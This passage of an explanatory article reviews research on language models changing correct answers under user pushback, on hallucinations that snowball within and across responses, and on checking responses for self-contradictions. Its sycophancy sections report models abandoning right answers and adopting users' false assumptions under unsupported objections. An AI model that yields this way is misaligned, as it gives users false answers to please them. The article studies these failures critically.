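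An unsupported objection can lower confidence in a true answer, so the fall is only weak evidence of an error. Some of the uncertainty an objection brings out was already there, and repeated sampling could have found it without the objection. Huang and Zhang also asked each moral question 21 times without any pushback. A mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers were split than on questions where all 21 agreed. But even a unanimous answer could change. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same verdict all 21 times on a vignette about rinsing an open wound with water, then reversed it after one line of disagreement.

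### How often right answers become wrong

*Are You Sure?* (2023) introduced the FlipFlop experiment, an early measurement of how models respond to objections. Ten models classified examples from seven tasks, and a simulated user then challenged their answers. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 17%.

A changed answer can also be an improvement, which some headline figures obscure. SycEval, a 2025 test with maths and medical questions, uses objections that escalate from a plain contradiction to a fabricated citation. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites SycEval's overall sycophancy rate of 58.2%, with right answers becoming wrong in 14.7% of cases. *FIGS* (2026) explains that SycEval counts any change in correctness as sycophancy, including from wrong to right. The remaining 43.5% must therefore be corrections, about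 three times as many as the harmful changes.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found the opposite pattern. After pushback, a Qwen model and a Llama model changed 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers to wrong ones, but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers. These figures aren't directly comparable with SycEval's, which are shares of all cases. The two rates for each model also aren't symmetric, because a changed answer can be wrong in many ways but right in only one.

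An objection's effect also depends on whether it names an answer. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) audited SycEval in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* and found that its templates name a target answer in only some conditions. Naming one made small open models 14.1 to 49.5 points more likely to give the answer the user asserted. An objection that names the right answer will therefore produce many more corrections than one that only expresses doubt.

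Repeated objections can compound these changes. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a conversation as a Markov chain, in which an answer switches between correct and incorrect with fixed probabilities at each turn. If the Qwen model's rates stayed the same at every objection, its accuracy would eventually settle at 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.418), or about 23%, whatever it was at the start. Real rates probably change during a conversation, so this figure is a rough guide to the direction of change, not a forecast.

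Tang and colleagues tested models over as many as 25 turns on 100 questions with a false assumption built in. A second language model played a user who believed the assumption, never gave way, and made a new one-sentence argument each turn, usually based on a known fallacy. The model under test "collapsed" if it asserted the false assumption as a general truth. The collapses in the table include questions on which a model failed to give the correct position at the outset, which are also listed separately.

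| Model | Not correct at turn 1 | Collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 45% | 65% |

Even GPT-5.6 Terra, which held out best, gave up 63 of the 98 positions it had initially got right. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have affected its score. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 86% of a sample from these questions. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, but the rates are already high after five. The simulated user was always wrong and each conversation ended at the first collapse, so the test can't show how often models correct themselves or return to the right answer.

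Just asking "Are you sure?" once can be much less damaging. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that the question changed none of the right answers in some models and four (20%) in GPT-5.2, though there were only 20 right answers per model.

### When the user is right

An objection can be evidence that an answer is wrong, so a model should not ignore every objection. Suppose users object to 40% of a model's wrong answers but only 10% of its right ones. If the model's confidence in an answer is 0.80, an objection should lower it to 0.50, because the answer is now as likely to be right (0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08) as wrong (0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08). If the same user repeats the objection without adding anything, there is little reason to lower the confidence further.

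Some models respond to an objection by checking their work. Huang and Zhang gave six models an arithmetic task with known answers. Under pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations far more often, and most of the replies that included them ended with the correct answer. After a mild challenge, it was 65 percentage points more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any new calculation, and after an opposing opinion it was 16.5 percentage points more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. On this task, a changed answer would therefore be a useful sign of an earlier error in Sonnet 4.6 but a misleading one in Haiku 4.5.

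Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured unsupported changes and justified corrections separately in four small open models. When a user proposed a wrong answer without evidence, the models gave up between 17% and 74% of their right answers, averaged over four datasets. When they received a relevant reference note, they corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong ones. Training a model to resist pressure often made it worse at accepting evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, such training reduced unsupported changes in Llama 3.1 8B by 33 points, but also reduced justified corrections by 54 points.

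A simple count of changed answers is therefore a poor target. *BASIL* (2025) instead compares each change in belief with the change that Bayesian updating would require, and finds that the harm from sycophancy depends on whether a model already tends to update too much or too little.

The same problem arises when interpreting a model that stands firm. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. On half of the questions, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct. Opus 5's steadiness under objection thus came partly from a general resistance to new information, which would preserve its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

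## Why errors can multiply while the model stays certain

A model that doesn't correct a wrong answer may also build on it. Each new token depends on the preceding text, including the model's earlier statements, which it can't delete in an ordinary reply. If one of those statements is false, a fluent continuation will often agree with it and be false too.

Suppose the chatbot in the footbridge example gives 1911 a probability of 0.3 when it writes the date. It then adds that the town built the bridge for the coronation of George V, which took place that year, and gives this explanation a probability of 0.9. But the 0.9 is conditional on the bridge having opened in 1911. If the explanation can only be true for that date, and both probabilities are well calibrated, its chance of being true is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The model would look confident to someone who checked only the token probabilities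 of the second sentence. A search for contradictions would also find nothing, because the two sentences agree.

### Defending a wrong answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this effect "hallucination snowballing" in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. In one of their examples, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and supported this with the equation 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. When they asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly said that it does not.

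"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set was about whether a number was prime, the second about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third about whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities. The prime and flight questions generally need more steps of reasoning than a model can do while it produces a single token. Even so, ChatGPT began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 98% of the time, and GPT-4 96% of the time. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17%.

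The group extracted the false claim from the justification for each wrong answer and asked the same model about it in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%, so missing knowledge can't explain most of them. The correct reply to these checks was always "no", so a model that tended to say no would do better on them. But the models had made their errors on the senator and flight questions by saying yes, so that tendency can't fully explain the results.

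Reasoning before answering helped a lot. When told "Let's think step by step", the models got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong replies contained a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately, because an early mistake in the reasoning led to later ones. Many newer models reason before they answer, so this second kind of snowballing is probably more relevant to them than the kind that starts with a hasty yes or no. Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing in open-ended text too, but they didn't test it.

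### Comparing a model with a stronger one

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, Chakrabarti looked for snowballing in longer factual answers, such as biographies. The study covers open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families, with their reasoning modes switched off. Claude, with access to web search, judged most of the claims as supported or unsupported.

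The preprint compares each model with a larger reference model, usually from the same family. At every position in a response, the two models may give different probabilities to each candidate for the next token. Their disagreement about a token can be large even if they mostly agree on average, so the preprint separates the average disagreement from its spread. For a candidate token x,

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

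where p_M is the model's probability and p_O is the reference model's. A positive δ means that the model finds the token more likely than the reference does. If the tokens are weighted by the model's own probabilities, the average squared disagreement is

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

The average E[δ] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Chakrabarti calls the first term squared bias and the second term risk.

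Suppose the model gives 1911 and 1914 a probability of 0.5 each, while the reference gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, δ is 0.92 for 1911 and −0.47 for 1914. The average δ is 0.22, and each value is 0.69 away from it, so the variance is 0.48. The variance makes up nearly all of the average squared disagreement of 0.53, and the square of the average δ contributes the other 0.05.

The formula alone isn't evidence about hallucinations, because it holds for any quantity with a mean and a variance. The measurements are more informative. The spread's share of the squared disagreement rose from 31% in the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 49% in the 14-billion-parameter version.

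Chakrabarti contrasts both terms with entropy, which measures how evenly a model divides its probability among possible next tokens and can be calculated from the model's own probabilities alone. Part of the spread term, Var[δ], is the variance of log p_M, which also depends only on the model. Chakrabarti's claim in the preprint that the model could obtain no component of this term from itself is therefore too strong, though calculating the whole term does require the reference.

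The reference isn't the truth either. If both models gave the same false date the same probability, their disagreement about it would be zero.

### After the first false claim

Entropy and both kinds of disagreement jumped at the first token of a response's first unsupported claim. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, entropy lost half of its jump in less than one token. The average disagreement took 2.5 to 3.1 tokens to lose half of its jump, and its standard deviation took 3.4 to 4.6.

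This supports the idea that a model can look certain again while a stronger model still disagrees with it. But a lag of three to five tokens is only a few words, and the curves fitted to the data level off at similar heights. For the 8B model, entropy settled about 11% above its level before the false claim, and the spread settled about 9% above its own. The lag was shorter still when the reference was DeepSeek-V3, a model from a different family. Disagreement halved in about 1.6 tokens and entropy in 0.4.

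Chakrabarti also measured how often one unsupported claim followed another. The figures below come only from responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims, which excludes topics where a model got everything wrong.

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 | 1.08 |
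| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 | 1.40 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 21 | 1.54 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 21 | 1.71 |

The ratio grows with model size, and Chakrabarti concludes that errors compound more strongly in bigger models. But from 1.7B parameters upwards, the difference in percentage points barely changes, and the ratio keeps growing mainly because bigger models make fewer errors after a supported claim.

The pattern doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because neighbouring claims often concern the same thing. A model that knows little about someone's early career may make three mistakes in a row about it, even if none influences the others.

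To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti changed the token probabilities as the models generated text. Whenever the reference strongly favoured a token that the model had underrated, the procedure narrowed the spread of disagreement for a couple of tokens while keeping the average the same. In the best setting for each of six models, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by between 35% and 74%. For Qwen3 8B, it fell from 35% to 13%. Attempts to widen the spread brought no such improvement in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, so disturbing the text probably isn't enough by itself to produce the benefit.

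The tests used only about 20 responses from each Qwen3 and OLMo model, and Chakrabarti picked the best settings after seeing the results. The procedure needs the stronger model at every step, and it may work partly by suppressing tokens that are unlikely under that model. Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper limit on what such a method could achieve, since an ordinary chatbot has no stronger model available.

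A second version of the test provides weaker evidence than it appears to. Chakrabarti selected responses with two unsupported claims in a row and intervened only in the text between them, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. Because every selected response contained a second error, simply generating the passage again would also have prevented some of them. According to the table, the 8B model follows an unsupported claim with a supported one about 50% of the time without the intervention, yet the intervention prevented only 33% to 39% of its second errors. For the 1.7B model, the table's rate is 32%, and the intervention prevented 21% to 28%.

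### Does semantic entropy miss the later errors?

Semantic entropy, a common way to detect hallucinations, measures how much a model's repeated answers vary in meaning. In the four Qwen3 models up to 8B, it was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for those that started a run. The claims that followed another were also nearly four times as common. Chakrabarti concludes that detectors based on a model's own uncertainty miss most of the errors in a chain.

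The comparison doesn't establish this, because it includes only unsupported claims. A detector has to separate those from supported claims, and the preprint gives no entropy scores for the supported ones. For the 8B model, the average score was 0.255 for the first unsupported claim in a run and 0.167 for the later ones. If supported claims averaged 0.05, both groups would still stand out, but if they averaged 0.2, the later unsupported claims would seem more reliable than the supported ones.

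The preprint's way of applying semantic entropy could also give invented details low scores. The method compares each claim with 25 other responses to the same prompt and sorts them by whether they imply the claim, contradict it or leave it open. If the model makes up a detail that none of the other responses mention, all 25 may leave it open. The entropy is then zero, as it would be if all 25 implied the claim. Details late in a chain of errors probably appear in fewer of the other responses, so this could explain at least part of the drop.

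The preprint does compare supported and unsupported claims using disagreement with the reference model. A statistical model sorted tokens into three states by this disagreement, and the state with the highest disagreement separated the two kinds of claim with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71. That is better than guessing but far from reliable, and the method again requires a stronger model.

### Are bigger models less reliable?

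The preprint's main claim, that bigger models are less reliable, is based on how the error rate changes between the start and end of a response. The table shows this change for LongFact++, a set of prompts on many topics. The starting rates and relative increases come from the preprint, and the final rates are calculated from them.

| Qwen3 model | Error rate at the start | Error rate at the end | Rise in points | Relative rise |
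|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | about 72% | 9 | 14% |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | about 57% | 19 | 49% |
| 4B | 26.5% | about 49% | 23 | 87% |
| 8B | 21.2% | about 42% | 20 | 97% |
| 14B | 18.7% | about 34% | 15 | 82% |
| 32B | 11.1% | about 28% | 17 | 153% |

From the start of a response to the end, the 32B model's error rate more than doubles, while the 0.6B model's rises by only a seventh. But the 32B model is still far more accurate at the end than the 0.6B model is at the start. At both points, each model in the table makes fewer errors than any smaller one, so the biggest is still the best choice among them for factual accuracy.

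Relative increases also make the small models look steadier than they are. An error rate that starts at 63% can rise by at most 59% in relative terms, because it can't exceed 100%. The preprint's most dramatic figure, a 39-fold growth in degradation, comes from biographies, where the 1.7B model's error rate started at 90% and had almost no room to rise.

The odds of an error (its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening) have no upper limit. In the preprint's fits, the odds of an error in biographies rose over a response by a factor of about 2.3 for the 1.7B model, 5.9 for the 4B model and 5.2 for the 32B model. Degradation therefore seems worse in models larger than 1.7B, but it doesn't increase steadily with size.

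Snowballing alone may not explain the rise within a response. A biography usually opens with the best-known facts and then moves on to details that fewer sources mention. Error rates would then climb even if earlier mistakes had no effect on later claims. The statistical fit accounts for some responses being harder than others, but not for claims getting harder within a response.

### Factual errors over several turns

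Chakrabarti's study explicitly excludes dialogue. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured errors over three turns of conversation. Each conversation opened with one of 950 questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines or coding, and a second language model played the user and asked two follow-ups.

Outside coding, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim. The group's checker retrieved the source and counted the claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't fully support it. The checker skipped hedged statements, so the rates cover only claims that a model presented as fact. Its judgments of whether a source supported a claim matched those of human annotators 88% of the time. For coding, the checker flagged any response that tried to install, import or call something that doesn't exist.

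The rates were high even for models near the frontier in late 2025. Averaged over the four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was 60% without web search and 30% with it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning had rates of 54% and 38%. These rates include true claims with faulty citations as well as false claims.

In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models were conditioning on their earlier mistakes, since the same wrong references often came back. On research questions, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of its 166 wrong first-turn references (about 20%), and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%). Most wrong references didn't reappear, so direct repetition probably accounts for only part of the rise. A model could also build on a false claim without citing the same source again, which this count wouldn't capture.

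In coding, the rate fell in later turns. The group attributes this to conversations starting with broad requests and narrowing to small fixes, which left less room for invention. Changes in the questions could also raise the rate, since a follow-up about a legal case may ask for finer detail than the opening question did. To isolate the effect of earlier mistakes, researchers would have to correct the first reply in some conversations, leave it alone in others, and then ask the same follow-up in both.

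In *HalluHard*, the larger models in the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families had lower average hallucination rates. The rate was 85% for GPT-5-nano, 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for the full GPT-5. Among Anthropic's 4.5 models, it fell from 80% for Haiku to 66% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus.

In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked errors over 15 rounds, but their results provide little evidence about conversations. Each round added a passage of partly flawed or distracting text before a question, and the model answered again. For six small open models, hallucination rates started at roughly 80% to 94% and rose, reaching 100% in many of the tests with distracting text.

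The detector flagged an answer as a hallucination if any of three tests did, and one test flagged any name or number that wasn't in the reference answers. A correct answer with an extra detail could therefore count as a hallucination. The published scores also show four different models with exactly the same average similarity to the reference answers, to four decimal places, from the seventh round on. Different models are unlikely to match that closely, so the program may have scored the added text instead of the models' answers. If so, the rising hallucination rates don't measure what the models wrote.

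### Losing the task without inventing facts

In a much larger experiment, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found that models performed 39% worse on average when a simulated user revealed a task over several turns than when the models received the original instruction in one message. The experiment, reported in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured task performance and not hallucination. It included more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, on six kinds of task including coding, maths and summaries. The researchers split each complete instruction into pieces, and the simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn.

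In one of the maths problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. Only in the last part of the instruction does the user mention that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers "three hours" before then has made a reasonable calculation from what the user has said. With the melting, Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the model sticks with three, it has failed the task, but it hasn't invented a source or misstated a fact about the world. Fan and colleagues exclude such reasoning errors from their definition of hallucination. The final "three hours" would count under the broader definition of hallucination as a falsehood presented as fact.

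Most of the loss came from inconsistency between attempts. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. The 90th-percentile score, which represents a model at its best, fell by only 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. They found that models tended to attempt full answers too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then rely too heavily on those attempts. Even with the sampling temperature set to zero, which removes most of the randomness from each reply, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had gaps of around 30 points or more in these conversations.

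Long conversations don't always cause this loss. When the same group had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a document two sentences at a time, the models scored about as well as when they translated the whole document at once. Each new pair of sentences added to the translation without changing what the models had already done.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the main problem is a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than a lack of ability. On either account, a model can lose track of a task without its factual knowledge getting any worse, so the 39% drop shouldn't be read as a rise in hallucinations.

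However, the experiment offers some of the best evidence that a model's earlier replies can make its later ones worse. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces as a list in one message. When the user revealed them one at a time and then repeated them all in a final message, it scored 76.6. The model had the same information in both cases, but the second conversation also contained its earlier attempts. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to gather everything they have said into one message and send it in a new conversation.

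## Finding contradictions inside one response

When a model builds on a false claim, its later sentences often agree with the claim and the response reads smoothly. But sometimes a later sentence contradicts the claim, and a reader can tell from the response alone that it contains an error.

### What a conflict proves

When two statements contradict each other, at least one is false, and depending on their content, both may be. If a reply contains both "the footbridge opened in 1911" and "the footbridge did not open in 1911", exactly one of these is true. But if it gives two different opening dates, both could be wrong, and the same goes for most conflicting names and quantities.

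A simple model gives a rough idea of how often both statements are false. Suppose that a share p of a model's statements on some subject are right, that its errors are independent, and that a conflict is equally likely whenever at least one of two statements is wrong. Then, among conflicting pairs,

share with both statements false = (1 − p)² / (1 − p²) = (1 − p) / (1 + p)

If the model's accuracy is 90%, both statements are false in about 5% of conflicts. If it is 60%, both are false in 25%. Each statement is right with probability p / (1 + p), where p is the model's accuracy, so without other information neither date has better than even odds, however accurate the model usually is. Real errors aren't independent, but it is still plausible that the less a model knows about a subject, the more likely it is that both sides of a conflict are wrong.

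### Conflicts that disappear on closer reading

The proof works only if the two statements are incompatible. The strict test from *Beyond Correctness* requires both statements to be about the same object, time, conditions and measure, and excludes statements that the response withdraws. Many pairs that look contradictory fail this test, as these invented examples show.

| Apparent contradiction | Why both can be true |
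|---|---|
| The town had 8,000 inhabitants in 1950. The town had 12,000 inhabitants in 2020. | Different years |
| The city has 2 million people. The metropolitan area has 11 million. | Different areas |
| Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. Water boils at about 93 °C in a town 2,000 metres up. | Different air pressure |
| The typical household earns 30,000 a year. The average household earns 38,000. | Median and mean |
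| Critics called the film a failure. Its director called it a success. | Different people's opinions |
| The name may come from a river. It may also come from a saint. | Alternatives, with no commitment to either |

Contradictions are hard to judge when a response doesn't say whether two conflicting statements refer to different things. If it gives a town's population as 8,000 in one paragraph and 12,000 in another, with no years, the figures could come from different censuses. A checker that accepts every such explanation will never find a contradiction, while one that accepts none will flag many correct responses. A reasonable compromise is to accept a distinction only if the response states or clearly implies it.

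### Checking claims in pairs

The most direct way to find contradictions in a response is to compare its claims with one another. Suppose a chatbot writes: "The footbridge opened in 1911. It links the station to the market. Anna Reed designed it, and the mayor opened it in 1914." The checker first splits this into claims that can be true or false independently. It then replaces the pronouns, so "the mayor opened it in 1914" becomes "the mayor opened the footbridge in 1914". The four claims make six pairs, and a judge decides whether each pair is compatible.

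The judge can be an entailment model, which takes two sentences and classifies whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. It can also be a general language model with the strict test in its instructions. In this example, either kind of judge should flag only the two opening dates. The checker then quotes both original passages so that the user can assess the conflict.

Mistakes in the early steps can create contradictions that the response doesn't contain. If the mayor opened the market in 1914, the checker has replaced "it" with the wrong noun and the conflict isn't real. Splitting a sentence into claims can also remove a date or condition. A checker might extract "The town had two schools" from "In 1950 the town had 8,000 inhabitants and two schools" and compare it with a later sentence about the three schools there today. Each claim should keep its date and conditions,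 and the judge should ideally receive the surrounding text too.

Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *WSI-Agents*, built a check of this kind into a system that answers questions about images of tissue samples. A language model extracts N claims from a draft answer and gives each pair a compatibility score Gᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. The system then averages the scores:

φ = Σ Gᵢⱼ / [N(N − 1)/2], summed over all pairs with i < j

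Averaging the scores of all pairs of claims can hide a single contradiction. If 30 claims contain one incompatible pair and the other 434 pairs are fully compatible, the average φ is 434/435, or about 0.998. The lowest pair score would reveal the contradiction. Removing the consistency check lowered the system's average result on one set of pathology tasks from 0.637 to 0.607, but the check also tests whether the evidence in an answer supports its claims, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from losing the search for contradictions.

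The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of claims. Ten claims make 45 pairs, 30 make 435 and 60 make 1,770. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs, a response with 30 claims and no contradictions will produce about four false alarms on average. If the judge's mistakes are independent, about 99% of such responses will have at least one false alarm. To keep that share to 10% or less, the judge could wrongly flag only about one pair in 4,100.

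Comparing only claims on the same subject reduces the number of pairs to check. Thirty claims in six groups of five make 60 pairs, and the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.6. But the checker will miss any conflict between claims in different groups. The same procedure can compare claims from different turns, where the number of pairs grows even faster.

### Conflicts among three or more claims

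Some contradictions don't appear in any pair of claims. Suppose a reply states that Anna Reed was born in 1889, that the footbridge opened in 1911, and that she was 30 when it opened. Any two of these claims are compatible, but all three can't be true, because someone born in 1889 was at most 22 in 1911. A checker would have to examine claims in groups of three to find this, and 30 claims make 4,060 such groups.

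In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) check claims about order by drawing an arrow from each event to any event that a model places after it. If the model places A before B, B before C, and C before A, the arrows form a loop, and at least one of the three claims must be false. An algorithm can find such loops without testing every group of claims. Finding the smallest set of arrows whose removal would break every loop is much harder, so the researchers use an approximation.

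They also tested whether models notice contradictions that take several statements to establish. The prompt described the positions of objects on an imaginary map, using as many relations as objects, and the relations contradicted one another. A simplified version might place B three units east of A, C two units east of B, and A four units west of C. The first two relations put C five units east of A, but the third puts it only four. The models could either work out how two of the objects were related or point out the inconsistency.

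Across 380 samples, GPT-4o detected the inconsistency in 15%, Llama 3 8B in 9% and DeepSeek-V3 in 38%. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, detected it in 58%. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini detected it in 91.32% and o4-mini in 98.95%. A model that treats the map as coherent can answer the question from a few of the relations without encountering the conflict, which may explain GPT-4o's low score.

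All the samples were contradictory, so these figures don't measure how often a model would report a contradiction in consistent text, which a user would also need to know. A model that always reported an inconsistency would have scored 100%. The samples may not be independent, because the study's other imaginary map had 20 objects, which make exactly 380 ordered pairs, so the questions could all be about a single map. The contradictions were in the prompt, and a model might be better or worse at noticing contradictions in its own writing.

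Lin and colleagues also use an extreme example to show the limits of consistency. A model could describe a perfectly coherent world in which every country is at the North Pole and covers one square metre, and a search for contradictions would find nothing wrong with it.

### Reading the whole text at once

A checker can skip claim extraction and ask a language model whether the whole response contradicts itself. This takes one request instead of hundreds. The model also receives the dates, qualifications and corrections that make apparent conflicts harmless. However, it may not compare every pair of claims, and a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show the user where the contradiction is.

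Much of the evidence on this approach comes from ContraDoc, a 2024 collection of 891 news articles, Wikipedia passages and stories. Of these, 449 contain a planted contradiction and 442 don't. The contradictory documents average 38 sentences, which would make about 700 pairs of claims even if each sentence held only one.

In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model flagged a document as contradictory and whether it quoted the sentence planted to create the contradiction. GPT-4o flagged 76.3% of the contradictory documents, but also 39.9% of the clean ones. It quoted the planted sentence in 70.3% of the contradictory documents it flagged, and therefore in 53.6% of all the contradictory documents (0.763 × 0.703).

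The group tried to improve this with a method called redact-and-retry. The model reads the document and quotes the sentences it identifies as contradictory. A program deletes those sentences and prompts the model again with the remaining text, repeating until the model finds no more. The program then collects all the quoted sentences, and the model selects the ones it still labels inconsistent.

Tan and colleagues compared this with two other ways to use extra requests. In majority voting, the model reads the document several times and the most common verdict becomes the answer. In self-review, the model rechecks its first answer and changes it unless it is very confident.

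| Model and method | Contradictory documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Planted sentence quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one reading | 76.3% | 39.9% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o, redact-and-retry with filter | 76.3% | 39.9% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o, majority voting | 78.7% | 29.7% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o, self-review | 67.0% | 14.4% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, one reading | 61.6% | 25.4% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, redact-and-retry with filter | 61.6% | 25.4% | 40.8% |
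| Llama 3.2 90B, majority voting | 61.2% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, self-review | 26.7% | 11.9% | 19.6% |

Redact-and-retry can't improve the verdict because it keeps the verdict from the first reading. It helped GPT-4o find the planted sentence slightly more often and made no real difference for Llama. Without the final filter, GPT-4o quoted the planted sentence in 63.4% of contradictory documents, but it also quoted more than six sentences per flagged document. It quoted almost the same number in documents it flagged wrongly, so a long list of evidence didn't indicate a real contradiction.

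A serious weakness of the filter is that its prompt contains only the quoted sentences, not the full document, so it may lack the text that a sentence contradicts. This mattered most when Tan and colleagues joined contradictory documents in pairs, which gave each new document two planted sentences. GPT-4o never quoted both after a single reading. Redact-and-retry found both in 35.1% of cases without the filter, but in only 5.4% with it.

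One of the group's measures also understates how well the models do. It is the share of quoted sentences that were planted, which for GPT-4o's correct flags was 35% after a single reading. But the prompt asks for sentences that contradict each other, and only one of them is planted, so a model that quoted exactly the right pair would score 50%.

Some of ContraDoc's contradictions would also fail the strict test. One of its eight types covers mismatched causes and effects, and its example is a door that opens after someone slams it. But a slammed door can bounce open. Another type covers changes of opinion, such as a doctor who praises a project in one sentence and dislikes it in another, but people change their minds. A model that finds no contradiction in such a document may be applying a stricter definition rather than missing something.

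### Newer judges on the same documents

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue et al., October 2026) tested six much newer models on the same 891 documents. One was gpt-6-sol, a general language model from OpenAI, which gave a verdict and a probability but no explanation. The other five were decision models, which only choose between fixed verdicts and give each a probability. Balanced accuracy, in the last column, is the average of the share of contradictory documents a judge flags and the share of clean ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%.

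| Judge | Contradictory documents missed | Clean documents flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 31% | 13% | 77.7% |
| pplx | 45% | 5% | 75.0% |
| jev | 49% | 14% | 68.5% |
| gpt-6-luna | 56% | 8% | 68.2% |
| clef | 73% | 1% | 62.9% |
| d1 | 81% | 2% | 58.9% |

The best judge still missed almost a third of the contradictions. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy, calculated from Tan and colleagues' figures, is 68.2% after one reading and rises to 76.3% after self-review, only slightly below gpt-6-sol's. The prompts differed, so the two models' scores aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that self-review can improve accuracy about as much as using a newer model, and gpt-6-sol might do better if it had to explain or review its verdict.

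Detection depended heavily on how the contradiction was put into the document. The decision model pplx caught 91% of contradictions made by adding a sentence, but only 32% of those made by replacing one. An added sentence probably sits alongside the statement it contradicts. A replacement removes the original statement, so the new sentence may conflict only with something the rest of the document implies. I expect many contradictions in chatbot responses to be of this less obvious kind, in which case the overall figures are too optimistic.

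Reasoning was harder to check than documents. Liu and colleagues also tested judges on 755 step-by-step solutions and arguments from the ROSCOE collection. gpt-6-sol missed 63% of the faulty ones and flagged 7% of the others. Outside arithmetic, every judge performed close to chance. The ROSCOE label covers incoherent reasoning as well as contradictions, so some of the missed faults may not strictly be contradictions.

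Combining judges didn't help detect contradictions either. The group passed a decision model's least confident verdicts to another decision model, which improved the detection of factual errors. But for contradictions in the two collections together, the best results came from passing on nothing and letting pplx decide alone. Of the documents and arguments that pplx or gpt-6-sol got wrong, both models got half wrong, so a second opinion often repeats the first mistake. Gpt-6-sol was also often confident when it was wrong, stating at least 90% confidence in 69% of its mistakes across all five kinds of error in the study.

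Neither study compares whole-text reading with pairwise checking on the same documents, so it isn't clear which finds more contradictions. A pairwise checker could flag possible contradictions, and a model with the full text could then apply the strict test to each quoted pair, which would remove some false alarms.

### How much an alarm is worth

About half of the documents in ContraDoc are contradictory, which makes every judge look more useful than it would be in practice. *Beyond Correctness* measured how often recent models contradict themselves in a single response, using 2,415 questions about images. A judge model found a contradiction in 2.74% of responses, averaged over 25 models, each tested with and without a separate reasoning stage. GPT-5.5's rate was 0.75% without the reasoning stage and 0.14% with it. For Qwen3.5 0.8B, a very small model, the rate was 27% without it and 34%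 with it.

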